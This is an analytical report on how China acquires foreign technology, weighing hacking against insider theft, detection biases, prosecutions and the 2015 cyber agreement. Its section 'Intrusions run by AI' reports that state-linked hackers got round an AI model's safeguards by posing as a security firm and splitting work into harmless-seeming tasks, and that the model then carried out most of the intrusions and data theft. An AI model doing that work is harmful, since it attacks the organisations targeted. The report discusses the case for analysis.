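A method's detection rate is the share of thefts by that method that ever become publicly known. The number of hacks in the public record is therefore the true number of hacks multiplied by hacking's detection rate, and the same goes for insider thefts. Dividing the hacking figure by the insider figure and rearranging gives:

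*true odds of hacking to insiders = observed odds × (insider detection rate ÷ hacking detection rate)*

CSIS classed 46% of its incidents as cyber espionage. If we assume for simplicity that insiders were responsible for the other 54%, the data contain 0.85 hacks for every insider theft. If hacks come to light half as often as insider thefts, the true ratio is 0.85 × 2, or 1.70, and hacking's true share is 1.70 ÷ 2.70, or 63%.

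| How often hacks come to light, compared with insider thefts | True hacks per insider theft | Hacking's true share |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth as often | 4.26 | 81% |
| Half as often | 1.70 | 63% |
| Equally often | 0.85 | 46% |
| Twice as often | 0.43 | 30% |

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so rates of 5% and 10% give the same answer as 40% and 80%. On the CSIS figures, hacking becomes the more common method once insider thefts are about 17% more likely than hacks to come to light. In the recount of technology thefts, with 56 probable insider cases and 23 clear intrusions, insider thefts would have to be about 2.4 times as likely to come to light.

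Nobody has measured either rate. A theft appears on a list only if someone notices it, connects it with China and makes it public, and the evidence on each step is patchy.

### How intrusions come to light

Hackers can go unnoticed for a long time, as Unit 61398 and the CuckooBees group did. Asia Economy's *It Takes SMEs an Average of 106 Days to Respond* reports that small and medium-sized South Korean firms took more than three months, on average, to start investigating a break-in. Many of those cases involved ransomware, where the attackers reveal themselves by demanding money. Spies have no reason to do that, so they probably stay hidden longer. But this evidence comes only from intrusions that someone eventually found, so it can't show how many were never found.

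Victims often learn of an intrusion from someone else, as happened at Safran and in the CuckooBees case. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, surveys firms every year about theft, industrial espionage and sabotage. Its *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026) asked affected firms how they knew who had attacked them or from where. Half of the firms that knew either had received information from the authorities, up from 24% two years earlier. Detecting hacking therefore depends partly on what security agencies know and are willing to share.

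The same survey hints at how much firms miss. Of the 1,003 firms, 67% were sure they had suffered an incident in the previous year, and another 29% only suspected one. The share with only a suspicion had averaged 10% from 2021 to 2025. Ralf Wintergerst, Bitkom's president, says that undetected cases are increasing and that intelligence services now work more professionally and covertly. The share that was sure fell by 20 percentage points in a year, which fits his explanation, but firms may also have become quicker to suspect attacks they can't find.

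A firm that finds hackers may keep quiet about it. *Nine percent of businesses in Germany fell victim to espionage* notes that victims often fear for their reputation among investors, customers and staff. Hacking can still become public without the victim's help, because security companies win business by publishing their discoveries. They can describe the hackers and malware without naming the firms that lost data. Insider theft rarely becomes public this way, because an engineer who copies files at one company seldom leaves evidence that an outside researcher could find.

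Prosecutors can also make a hack public without arresting anyone, as they did with Unit 61398 and APT10. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) identified 17 defendants whom prosecutors had charged publicly while they were beyond the reach of American police. All but one were of Chinese descent. Some may have been engineers who had already moved to China. Prosecutors can instead keep an indictment sealed in the hope that the defendant will travel somewhere police can make an arrest. Announcing the charges gives up that chance, so prosecutors may have charged other hackers without naming them.

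Campaigns with more victims are also more likely to come to light. Suppose each victim has a 5% chance of finding the hackers and exposing them publicly. If the victims' chances are independent, a campaign against 45 organisations, about the size of APT10's first, has a 90% chance of exposure (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). A campaign against five organisations has a 23% chance, and a theft from a single company has a 5% chance. The chances aren't actually independent, because many victims use the same security products. Even so, the largest campaigns are probably well represented in the public record, while many small ones are missing.

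The correction therefore depends on whether the count is of campaigns or victims. Hacking's detection rate could well be higher than the rate for insiders if each campaign counts once, as it does in much of the CSIS list, but it could be lower if each victim counts separately, because the exposure of a campaign doesn't reveal everyone it hit.

### How insider thefts come to light

Resignations give employers a reason to look for theft. The company can check what a departing engineer downloaded in the final weeks and ask why. An employee who stays doesn't prompt that check. Dongfan Chung, the Boeing engineer, helped China for decades before the FBI searched his house. Thieves who change jobs are therefore probably easier to catch than thieves who stay, so the public record may overstate departing employees' share of insider theft.

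Many companies miss the warning signs even when an employee is about to leave. A study of South Korean trade secret judgments, *국내 산업보안범죄의 유형별 실태 및 시사점* ("Domestic industrial security crime by type, and its implications"), found that many insiders took information to use in a new job or their own business, and concluded that firms are very poor at spotting warning signs in their staff. Avago discovered its loss only by chance.

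The lists also include failed insider thefts, because some insiders were arrested at airports. Failed hacks are rarely listed, because phishing emails that nobody opens are routine. The attempt on Mandiant's own staff became public only because Mandiant mentioned it in its report on Unit 61398. Insiders' share of completed thefts is therefore probably lower than their share of listed cases.

Other insider thefts never become public because the employer handles them privately. *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) gives several reasons to avoid a criminal case under the Economic Espionage Act. The standard of proof is higher than in a civil lawsuit, the grand jury investigation can be long, and the victim doesn't receive damages. A company that wants its files back and a promise not to use them may do better with a private settlement. Settling also lets the company avoid telling customers that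 it failed to protect its secrets, and perhaps theirs.

Asia Economy's *Endless Technology Theft from SMEs* cites a survey that put technology infringements against small and medium-sized South Korean firms at 474 a year. Many victims don't start a dispute, because they expect long litigation, have trouble proving their case or fear losing a large customer. In 2025 South Korean police detected 155 technology leaks from such firms, according to BizHankook's *The Culprit is an Insider* (2026). That is about a third of the survey's figure, but it is only a rough guide to the share of infringements police detect, because an infringement by a customer may not be a crime.

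Some thefts, such as photographing a screen, leave no trace. A hacker, by contrast, has to get in from outside, and the login may look odd to someone who checks. In Bitkom's survey, 68% of the firms that knew something about their attackers had learned it from log files, the automatic records of activity on a computer. Only 6% had learned it from unusual behaviour by people or in business processes, and 6% from tips or confessions by people involved. An employee who logs in with their own password looks normal in the logs, though a hacker with a copied password can too.

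Even the cases that investigators know about mostly stay out of public view. Lewis's *Criminalizing China* cites the FBI director's 2019 statement that the bureau had more than 1,000 investigations involving economic espionage or related theft. Prosecutors file only about 10 to 15 cases a year under the Economic Espionage Act, according to Fang and Li. Part of the gap arises because some investigations last for years, and some end in other charges or clear the suspect. The FBI hasn't said how many of its investigations concern insiders.

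### What prosecutors choose to charge

Prosecutors influence the record by deciding whom to investigate, when to bring charges and which cases to announce. Under the China Initiative, the Justice Department put extra effort into trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage from 2018 to 2022. An engineer in California is usually easier to arrest than a hacker in Shanghai. The extra effort may therefore have raised the detection rate for insiders more than for hackers.

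Kim found that most charges under the Initiative did not allege even an attempt to steal secrets. The Initiative concentrated heavily on university scientists, but only 3% of Economic Espionage Act cases since 1996 alleged a theft from an academic research institution. Counting every Initiative defendant as a spy would greatly exaggerate the number of insiders.

Critics also accuse prosecutors of charging people of Chinese descent on weak evidence. In 2015 FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, for allegedly emailing blueprints of a secret device called a pocket heater to China. The blueprints he emailed were for a different device and were already public. Prosecutors dropped the charges.

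Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018) examined whether cases like Xi's were part of a pattern, using 136 Economic Espionage Act cases filed between 1996 and 2015 against 187 individual defendants. Kim called defendants "possibly innocent" if they were acquitted, had all charges dropped, or pleaded guilty only to making false statements. This described 21% of defendants with Chinese names and 11% of those with Western names. The difference was statistically significant, but the 21% represents only ten people, and Kim stresses that dropped charges don't prove innocence.

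Kim offers two explanations besides open hostility. Prosecutors who already think of Asian Americans as likely spies may read ambiguous evidence as conclusive. Prosecutors may also file charges early because they fear a suspect will flee to China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Either would lead them to bring more cases that later collapse.

Fang and Li tried to distinguish prejudice from a reasonable belief that Chinese suspects are more often guilty. They collected 253 cases with 419 defendants, including 35 companies, and applied the "outcome test", which economists have also used to study police searches. If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against one group, a larger share of that group's cases should fail in court. Among defendants whose cases had closed, 30% of the 99 with Chinese names had won a dismissal or acquittal, compared with 18% of the other 215.

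A difference in averages doesn't prove prejudice, though. Suppose prosecutors charge everyone whose chance of conviction is above 70%. If most suspects in one group are just above 70%, while most in another are near 95%, the first group will be acquitted more often even though prosecutors applied the same standard to everyone. To detect a double standard, we would have to compare the weakest cases prosecutors brought against each group.

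Fang and Li address this problem with a model. Prosecutors gain 1 from each conviction and lose *t* for each prosecution, so they are willing to charge any suspect whose probability of guilt is at least *t*. Potential spies know this, so if prosecutors pursue one kind of suspect more often, people of that kind steal less, until their probability of guilt falls to exactly *t*. Every case in this model is therefore borderline, and the average conviction rate reveals *t*. A lower rate for Chinese defendants means a lower *t*, which Fang and Li define as prejudice.

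It's a strong assumption that people considering theft know how likely prosecutors are to charge someone like them and adjust their behavior to match, so Fang and Li also compared arguably borderline cases. They found the same pattern.

The comparison of closed cases also omits 33 defendants who had fled or stayed abroad, 24 of whom had Chinese names. If courts had convicted all 33, the failure rates would be 24% for Chinese defendants and 17% for others, a gap of 7 percentage points instead of 12. But courts probably would not have convicted all of them. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, stayed in China for years after her indictment, and a jury acquitted her on every count when she stood trial.

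In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, Mulvenon rejects Kim's study as flawed in method and evidence. He concludes that nationality, not ethnicity, is the key variable in China-related technology theft. The distinction matters because a Chinese citizen may have closer ties to Chinese institutions than an American of Chinese descent, and may find it easier to leave. Lewis (2021), commenting on Kim's updated study, says its cases can't be used to separate the effect of Chinese heritage from that of Chinese citizenship.

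Fang and Li tried to separate them by recording each defendant's nationality. They counted 57 American citizens among 159 defendants with Chinese names. Prosecutors charged these Chinese Americans with an average of 2.4 more counts of trade secret theft than citizens of other ethnicities, but the two groups were convicted on a similar number. This is evidence that nationality doesn't explain how prosecutors treat defendants. Mulvenon's conclusion is about who steals, so it could be right even if prosecutors are prejudiced.

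The dispute has a limited effect on the insider share. If Kim and Fang and Li are right, some of the insider thefts on public lists never happened. Removing 30% of the 56 probable insider thefts from the CSIS recount would lower insiders' share from 69% to about 61%. That correction is probably too large, because some defendants who win a dismissal are guilty and many of the people on the list were convicted. Hacking accusations also need a correction, but nobody can estimate it from acquittals when the defendants stay in China and are never tried.

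Prejudice could also hide insiders. If agents concentrate on employees with Chinese names, they will find more thieves in that group and fewer elsewhere. Of the defendants in Fang and Li's China-related cases, 75% had Chinese names, 9% had Western names and 16% had other names. Unfair prosecutions may also make Asian Americans less willing to talk to investigators, as Kim argues, which would make real thefts harder to discover. In testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Yang (2026) accepted that Chinese economic espionage is a serious threat but warned against repeating broad suspicion based on ethnicity.

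If Mulvenon is right, the cases involve many Chinese nationals because Chinese nationals commit many of the thefts, and there is less reason to discount the insider entries. But knowing a thief's nationality, or who benefited, doesn't help much in determining how the theft was carried out.

Incident lists that rely on press releases will also tend to contain too high a share of China-related cases. Of the cases that Fang and Li found by searching federal court records, 33% allegedly benefited China, compared with 46% of those they added from prosecutors' press releases. The press releases mostly covered later years, when China-related cases were more common, which may explain part of the gap. But Kim found that the Justice Department was much more likely to publicise cases against people with Asian names. It is less clear whether these lists contain too many insiders, because prosecutors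 publicise large hacking indictments too.

Searching court records still misses some cases. When Kim compared his search results with a law firm's database, he found 43 more cases, ten of them from two court districts that don't allow searches by statute. His search had therefore found at most about three-quarters of the cases in public court files.

### Surveys and police figures abroad

Surveys of companies avoid some of these problems because they can include incidents that never led to a charge or a news story. In Bitkom's latest survey, affected firms attributed 76% of their losses to cyberattacks. When asked who was responsible, 62% named organised crime, 37% a foreign intelligence service, and 19% current or former employees who had acted deliberately. More than half traced at least one attack to China. These answers seem to support the view that hacking is the main method.

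However, the survey covers much more than economic espionage, including sabotage, stolen laptops and ransomware. Ransomware alone caused damage at a quarter of the firms. Bitkom puts total losses at €211 billion or more. Only about €58 billion of that came from counterfeit products, lost competitive advantages and patent infringement, the kinds of harm most likely to follow from stolen technology. Bitkom does not divide that €58 billion between hackers and insiders, so the 76% can't be treated as hacking's share of espionage losses.

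The choice of respondents may also skew the results toward hacking. Bitkom interviewed executives responsible for security, most of them in IT. They are well placed to know about a break-in that appears in their logs, but may never hear about an engineer who took drawings to a competitor. Legal or personnel staff might answer differently.

Glitz and colleagues used a broader German survey, the 2023 establishment panel of the Institute for Employment Research, which covers about 15,000 businesses of all sizes. About 9% reported a confirmed espionage attack in the previous five years. Of those, 61.5% said the attack involved hacking, 21% reported data theft, and almost 20% reported the theft of documents, prototypes or other physical objects. These categories don't separate insiders from outsiders. An employee who copied files could fall under data theft, and one who took a prototype could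 fall under physical theft. Some businesses may also have counted ransomware as hacking.

The gap between the two surveys, 67% of firms in one year and 9% in five, shows how much the results depend on the questions and the sample. Bitkom asks about sabotage and ordinary theft as well as espionage, and excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, which are less likely to be targets.

South Korean police figures show nearly the opposite. Police detected 179 technology leaks in 2025 and attributed 148 (83%) to insiders, according to BizHankook. Lee's *71% of Technology Leaks Caused by Insiders... Methods Evolve Including Cloud Exploitation* reports 71% for an earlier period, and Cho's *Police Arrest 317 Individuals in 9 Months* reports 91% for a 2022 crackdown. The study of court judgments also found insiders in more than 90% of cases, often acting together with outsiders, which suggests that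 competitors prefer recruiting an insider to breaking in themselves.

Only 33 of the 179 cases in 2025 went abroad, about 18 of them involving China, so the 83% mainly describes thefts between South Korean companies. The few figures for overseas leaks also point to insiders. Lee reports that they were behind all eight overseas cases in one police crackdown. The Korea Herald's *Nearly 4 in 10 S. Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026) reports that the country's intelligence service detected 107 overseas leaks from 2021 to 2025, but doesn't divide them by method.

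Police methods probably make insiders overrepresented in the South Korean figures. Of the 179 cases, 39 led to charges such as breach of trust, an offence that generally requires the thief to have held a position of trust. A company that suspects a former employee can also give police a name, which a company that finds foreign malware may be unable to do. The totals also depend on how hard police look. Police detected 46% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, and 33 of the 2025 cases came from a 100-day crackdown on overseas leaks.

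The detection formula can be used to calculate how much the South Korean police cases and the German survey would have to differ in what they pick up to explain the whole gap. Suppose that all 31 South Korean cases without an insider were hacks, and that insiders carried out every confirmed German attack that didn't involve hacking. The ratio of hacks to insider cases is then 0.21 in South Korea and 1.6 in Germany. If the true ratio were the same in both countries, police would have to pick up insider cases, relative to hacks, at almost eight times the rate that the German survey does.

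Some of that difference is probably real. The countries have different industries, and the German figures include small businesses with no technology worth recruiting an employee to steal, though criminals might still hack them for money. But the same pattern appears within the United States, where researchers who start from court records emphasise insiders and security companies emphasise hackers. How people collect cases probably explains much of their disagreement about which method is more common.

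Bitkom's survey also suggests that the public record misses many incidents of both kinds. In a single year, about 127 companies (19% of those affected) blamed deliberate acts by current or former employees. That is more than twice the number of probable insider thefts in the CSIS list, which covers more than two decades. About 248 companies blamed a foreign intelligence service. Many of these incidents had nothing to do with China or with technology, and some of the firms may have blamed the wrong people. But the survey covered only 1,003 companies.

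## Whether the mix has changed since 2015

Even a complete record would mix old thefts with new ones. The CSIS list begins in 2000, and many of its best-documented cases are more than ten years old. Since those cases, the PLA has reorganised its hackers, the American and Chinese presidents have agreed to limit commercial hacking, and American companies have improved their defences. Any of these changes could have affected how China steals technology.

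### The view from 2011

In October 2011 the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), which coordinated American efforts against foreign spies, told Congress that cyber tools were already a larger threat than traditional espionage methods. The cases in court, however, probably still involved mostly insiders. Seven Economic Espionage Act cases concluded in fiscal year 2010, and six had a link to China. The office didn't say how many of the six involved insiders, but it cited them straight after describing how Chinese organisations exploit employees' access, and the United States didn't charge any state hackers until 2014.

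The office's 2011 warning about cyber collection covered insiders as well as hackers, so it does not show that officials feared hackers more. Its definition of cyber collection included an employee who copies files to a thumb drive for a foreign rival. One of its examples was Dongfan Chung, the Boeing engineer. His 250,000 pages would have filled nearly four filing cabinets, but the same text would fit on one CD. The office was therefore warning in part that computers had made insiders more dangerous. In an annex, it called insiders the most dangerous approach to cyber economic espionage, because they can guide hackers or download the data themselves.

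The 2011 assessment is therefore a poor baseline for measuring a later shift from hacking to insiders. It also cites an estimate by Germany's domestic intelligence agency that insiders were involved in about 70% of economic espionage cases there. If that was right, insiders were already the main route in at least one country before defences improved.

### What the 2015 agreement covered

In *A New Old Threat*, a 2018 brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal and Laskai trace the agreement to the summer of 2015, when the Obama administration appeared ready to impose sanctions on state-owned companies and senior officials over hacking. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi Jinping's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a high-ranking Party official, to negotiate.

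According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the United States and China agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by cyber means "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also promised to help with each other's cybercrime investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year, and set up a hotline. The Chinese bodies named for the talks included the MSS, which American prosecutors later accused of directing several of the largest hacking campaigns.

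The promise did not cover hacking for national security, so a Chinese official could argue that stealing from a defence contractor was allowed. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) calls the result a grey zone. The security company FireEye found such a case at an American software company. Hackers who had first broken in during 2012 came back in 2014 to package files on navigation projects, and returned in early 2016 to look at files on the same project. Navigation technology has both military and commercial uses, so without knowing who received the files, nobody could say whether the theft would break the promise.

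The agreement also did not cover recruiting employees. If China had kept its promise and still wanted the same technology, it would have had a reason to rely more on insiders.

### How far hacking fell

Most accounts of what happened next rely on FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, reviewed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. According to Segal and Laskai, the monthly number fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 for April 2014 and fewer than five for May 2016.

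These are counts of intrusions active in each month, so an intrusion that lasted a year is counted twelve times. The counts for the last months are probably too low. If hackers still stayed in networks for about a year, as Unit 61398 had, many companies with hackers in their networks in May 2016 would not yet have known it when FireEye published its report in June. Late discovery can't explain the whole decline, because the counts began to fall in mid-2014 and victims had two years to find those intrusions.

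The decline is hard to credit to the agreement because it began more than a year before Xi's visit in September 2015. FireEye did see a further drop just before the visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. After the agreement, thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their targets included four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, although FireEye did not see the hackers take any data from those four.

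CSIS describes a similar dip in its chart of incidents and says that it reversed within a year of the agreement. The recovery appears slower in its list, which has ten entries for 2015, four for 2016, 11 for 2017 and 20 for 2018. There are none between April 2016 and March 2017. Hacking entries alone had been falling since 2013, from ten that year to seven in 2014, four in 2015 and one in 2016, before rising to 13 in 2019.

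Many entries in the CSIS list carry the date of an announcement rather than the date of the theft. The one hacking entry for 2016 is a complaint by U.S. Steel about an earlier theft, and an entry for 2017 concerns hackers who had started in 2011. The dip in the list may therefore partly reflect fewer announcements in that period.

### Restraint, reorganisation or concealment

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that some American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word. The best evidence for deliberate restraint is that Chinese hackers remained busy elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites the security company Kaspersky's finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016.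 One group that FireEye followed stopped attacking American organisations and moved on to Taiwan, India and Japan, while still using hacked American servers. A group that had lost its staff or funding would probably not have behaved this way.

Others attribute the decline to changes inside China. According to CSIS, Xi clamped down early in his presidency on PLA units that seemed to be stealing commercial technology and passing it to private companies for cash or favours. At the end of 2015 he moved the army's hackers into a new Strategic Support Force. MERICS says the PLA then concentrated on preparing for combat, while the MSS guided a "freelance cyber army" of contractors. The decline began in mid-2014, so the new force could not have started it. The clampdown could have contributed, as could the May 2014 indictment of the five PLA officers, which came a month after the peak that FCW reports.

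A third possibility is that hackers became harder to find. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may instead have moved the work from noisy PLA units to more skilled MSS operators. Later indictments support part of this. The campaigns by the MSS's Hainan department and by APT10 continued through the supposed lull. Employees of the security firm Boyusec also allegedly hacked three companies between 2011 and May 2017. Prosecutors announced none of these cases before November 2017.

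Concealment probably doesn't account for the whole decline, because officials with access to secret intelligence also believed that activity had fallen. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement but that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) also reports lower volumes of activity than before the agreement. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* criticises a press article for suggesting that the threat had kept growing.

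Chinese hacking of American companies most likely did fall, though by less than FireEye's figures suggest. The fall began before the agreement, and the agreement may have prolonged it. In December 2018 the UK government accused parts of the Chinese government of breaking a similar promise to Britain, in *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*. MERICS sees a considerable increase in volume and sophistication since 2016. Segal and Laskai suggest that trade disputes with the Trump administration may have left China with little to gain from restraint.

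For a few years, then, insiders probably accounted for a larger share of new thefts, but only because there was less hacking.

### Have better defences pushed thieves towards people?

INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025) argues that there has been a more lasting change. It says that as American cyber defences have strengthened over the last decade, adversaries have increasingly recruited employees, students and researchers, and placed their own collectors in companies and university programmes.

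The idea is plausible, because a thief who finds one route blocked may try another, and an employee's access gets around many defences against outsiders. But INSA gives no figures for either method over time. Its main statistic comes from a review of 865 cases of Chinese espionage and illegal technology exports. More than 60 of them (about 7%) involved Chinese universities or professors. This does not show whether that share is growing.

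A proper test would need the number of attempts by each method in each year, dated by when the theft began rather than when prosecutors announced it, and some idea of whether detection had changed. A comparison between companies would be better still. If strong defences lead thieves to recruit insiders instead of hacking, companies that improve their defences should see fewer intrusions and more recruitment attempts than similar companies that don't. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Kao and Tadepalli could at least use their cyber labels to check whether the proportions had changed.

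Sorting the CSIS list by period gives a rough answer. At first sight it supports INSA, because hacking's share of the entries falls.

| Period | Hacking entries | Other entries | Hacking's share | Other entries about stolen technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 21 | 14 | 60% | 12 or 13 |
| 2016–2019 | 31 | 23 | 57% | 15 or 16 |
| 2020–2022 | 27 | 36 | 43% | 13 to 16 |

Hacking's share of the entries fell even though hacking entries rose from seven a year in the first period to nine in the last. The other entries grew faster, and most of that growth had nothing to do with stealing technology. At least 20 of the 36 other entries from 2020 to 2022 concern matters like undisclosed grants, visa fraud, former CIA officers and the harassment of dissidents. Entries about people who stole technology stayed at roughly four or five a year. Five of those in the last period repeat cases already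 on the list, and without them that period's rate is three or four a year.

The list provides no sign that technology thieves have moved from hacking to insiders, but it is too small and uneven to rule out a modest shift. The hacking entries also include repeats and break-ins at government agencies.

Even a real fall in hacking's share of known thefts would be hard to interpret. If there were 60 known hacks for every 40 known insider thefts, and hackers then became so careful that only half as many of their thefts came to light, there would be 30 known hacks for every 40 known insider thefts. Hacking's share would drop from 60% to 43%, as it does in the table, even though hackers were stealing as often as before. Prosecutors could have a similar effect by concentrating on insiders, as they did under the China Initiative from 2018. Better defences might also increase the number of known insider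 cases, because software that records downloads can catch an employee as well as an intruder.

Other sources also give little support to INSA's view. In the South Korean police figures, insiders' share was no higher in 2025 than in 2022, although the two figures come from different kinds of enforcement. ITIF's report sorts thefts by type but, despite its title, doesn't measure change over time. In 2018 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center wrote that hacking remained a relatively cheap and productive way to steal intellectual property "despite advances in cybersecurity". Like INSA, it published no data to support its judgement, but it was writing three years into the decade in which INSA sees a turn towards people.

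INSA says that China uses hacked and commercial data to identify people who could provide access. If so, more hacking would lead to more recruitment of insiders, which is a reason to doubt that one method is replacing the other.

### Chinese intrusions since 2024

Recent cases show that Chinese hacking continues on a large scale, and in 2026 American intelligence agencies still placed China among the most persistent cyber threats. But many of the best-known intrusions were not thefts of technology.

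Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers broke into American telecommunications companies, is mainly political spying. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and got into the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. Chinese hackers had gone after such companies before. CSIS lists a group that reached calling records and text messages at 13 or more telecommunications networks from 2016 onwards. Call records can show whom an official or a dissident is talking to, but a Chinese manufacturer can't use them to learn how to build anything.

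Another campaign, Volt Typhoon, seems to be preparation for sabotage. In February 2024 American agencies warned that its hackers were keeping access to water, energy, transport and communications systems so they could disrupt these systems in a crisis. They had been inside some of them for at least five years. MERICS had warned in 2023 that China was building capabilities it could later use this way. Neither campaign belongs in a count of economic espionage, though both show that Chinese hackers can stay inside large, well-funded companies for a long time.

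The role of private contractors is clearer than it was in 2015. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged eight employees of a Chinese company, i-Soon, along with two police officers. The department said i-Soon had worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the Ministry of Public Security, and billed $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Most of the targets prosecutors described were political, such as dissidents, news organisations and foreign ministries.

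Another contractor's case does involve research. ITIF reports that Italy arrested Xu Zewei in July 2025 at the United States' request. Xu had worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock while taking direction from the MSS's Shanghai bureau. American prosecutors accuse him of helping to hack universities that were studying COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The alleged hacking took place in 2020 and 2021, so the arrest is evidence about those years rather than 2025.

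China also uses the law to learn about flaws in software. Since 2021, according to MERICS, companies operating there have had to report any they discover to the authorities within two days, often before the maker has fixed them. ITIF cites Atlantic Council researchers who think the MSS almost certainly checks these reports for flaws its hackers could use.

The clearest recent example of hackers pursuing technology companies is a campaign that Google's security researchers described in September 2025 and linked to China. The victims included American law firms, technology companies and businesses that provide software to others. The hackers hid their malware, called Brickstorm, on network equipment that ordinary security software doesn't monitor, and they went undetected for an average of 393 days, about five weeks longer than the average for Unit 61398. Some Chinese hackers have clearly kept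 up with defences, though one unusually stealthy campaign can't show how well those defences work in general.

The researchers thought the hackers might be looking for flaws in the companies' products and for routes to their customers. Such a campaign is hard to classify because the same access could help steal a customer's designs or read a government's email, and the victim may never learn which the hackers wanted. MERICS adds that Chinese hackers often examine files inside the victim's network and send out only what they need, so even the amount of data they take may not reveal their purpose.

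### Intrusions run by AI

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, to carry out most of a hacking campaign. The group targeted about 30 organizations around the world, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers, financial institutions and government agencies. It succeeded in a small number of cases.

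The hackers built a system that gave Claude small, harmless-looking tasks, and they told it that it was working for a security firm testing a client's defences. Claude then examined the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected passwords. In some cases it also took data and sorted it by likely value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

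Anthropic did not name the victims or say what the hackers took from them, so the campaign can't be counted as a theft of technology. It matters more because, if an AI model can do most of the work for which Unit 61398 needed a large staff, a much smaller group could attack as many companies. The model also sorted stolen files, as Su Bin did for the hackers who broke into Boeing, a job that had required someone who understood aircraft.

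Cheaper hacking could shift the mix in the opposite direction from the one INSA describes. With a capable AI model, a Chinese company that wanted a single formula might be able to afford its own intrusion instead of hiring someone who knew the formula. Hacking would then spread to the kind of theft in which insiders have been most common. Such thefts might also be harder to trace. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its service, but a group that ran an AI model on its own computers would leave no record with the model's developer.

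## What has been documented at AI companies

The public record contains very few thefts from companies that develop advanced AI. In the best documented case, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied designs for the company's AI data centres while preparing to run a start-up in China. Most of the other insider cases with a Chinese beneficiary involve self-driving cars or chips, and the known intrusions at AI developers have no confirmed link to China. The largest allegations concern distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another.

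### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024) says his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that runs it and the AI models that use it. According to The Wire China, which followed the trial, he collected this information by copying text or taking screenshots from Google's intranet and saving them in the Notes app on his work laptop.

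In April 2022 a recruiter put Ding in touch with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a data-security start-up in Beijing, and the two men spoke in May. On 21 May Ding turned 129 files from the app into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Two more rounds that summer brought the total to nearly 600. Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. In August Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's software group about Google's intranet. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. He wrote that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge would not be once he had left the job.

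The uploads continued until spring 2023. The prosecutors' count of files rose from over 500 in the first indictment to over 1,000 in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* (2025), and to 1,255 at trial, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 105 of these documents contained trade secrets.

According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), the secrets included the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Neither the charges nor the accounts of the trial list model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Ding's method of pasting information into notes would hardly have worked for the weights of a large model, which can fill hundreds of gigabytes.

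Ding left Rongshu in April 2023, after several investors had turned the company down, and founded his own, Zhisuan. To get into MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme, he named a Google vice-president as a reference and gave an email address that prosecutors say he had created. MiraclePlus took a 7% stake in Zhisuan. According to a Zhisuan document, the company only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and then adapt it to China. Ding also sought partners, including a state-owned company in Shanghai, and applied to a talent programme in the city.

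Google's security software missed the uploads because it recognised confidential material by details such as a document's author and folder, which were lost when Ding pasted the text into notes. In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some with information about employees, and an investigator called Ding, who was in China. He denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, much as Xiaorong You had done at Coca-Cola. The investigator closed the case. Meanwhile, an intern was swiping Ding's badge in California, and Google didn't notice that his badge and laptop were in different countries.

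Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Two days later, someone outside Google told the company about a presentation he had given for MiraclePlus in Beijing. Google suspended his access within about an hour, searched its logs, and went to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his house on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing. The trial evidence shows that Google needed the tip to detect the theft, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting it. Without the tip, Ding would probably have left the country with the files.

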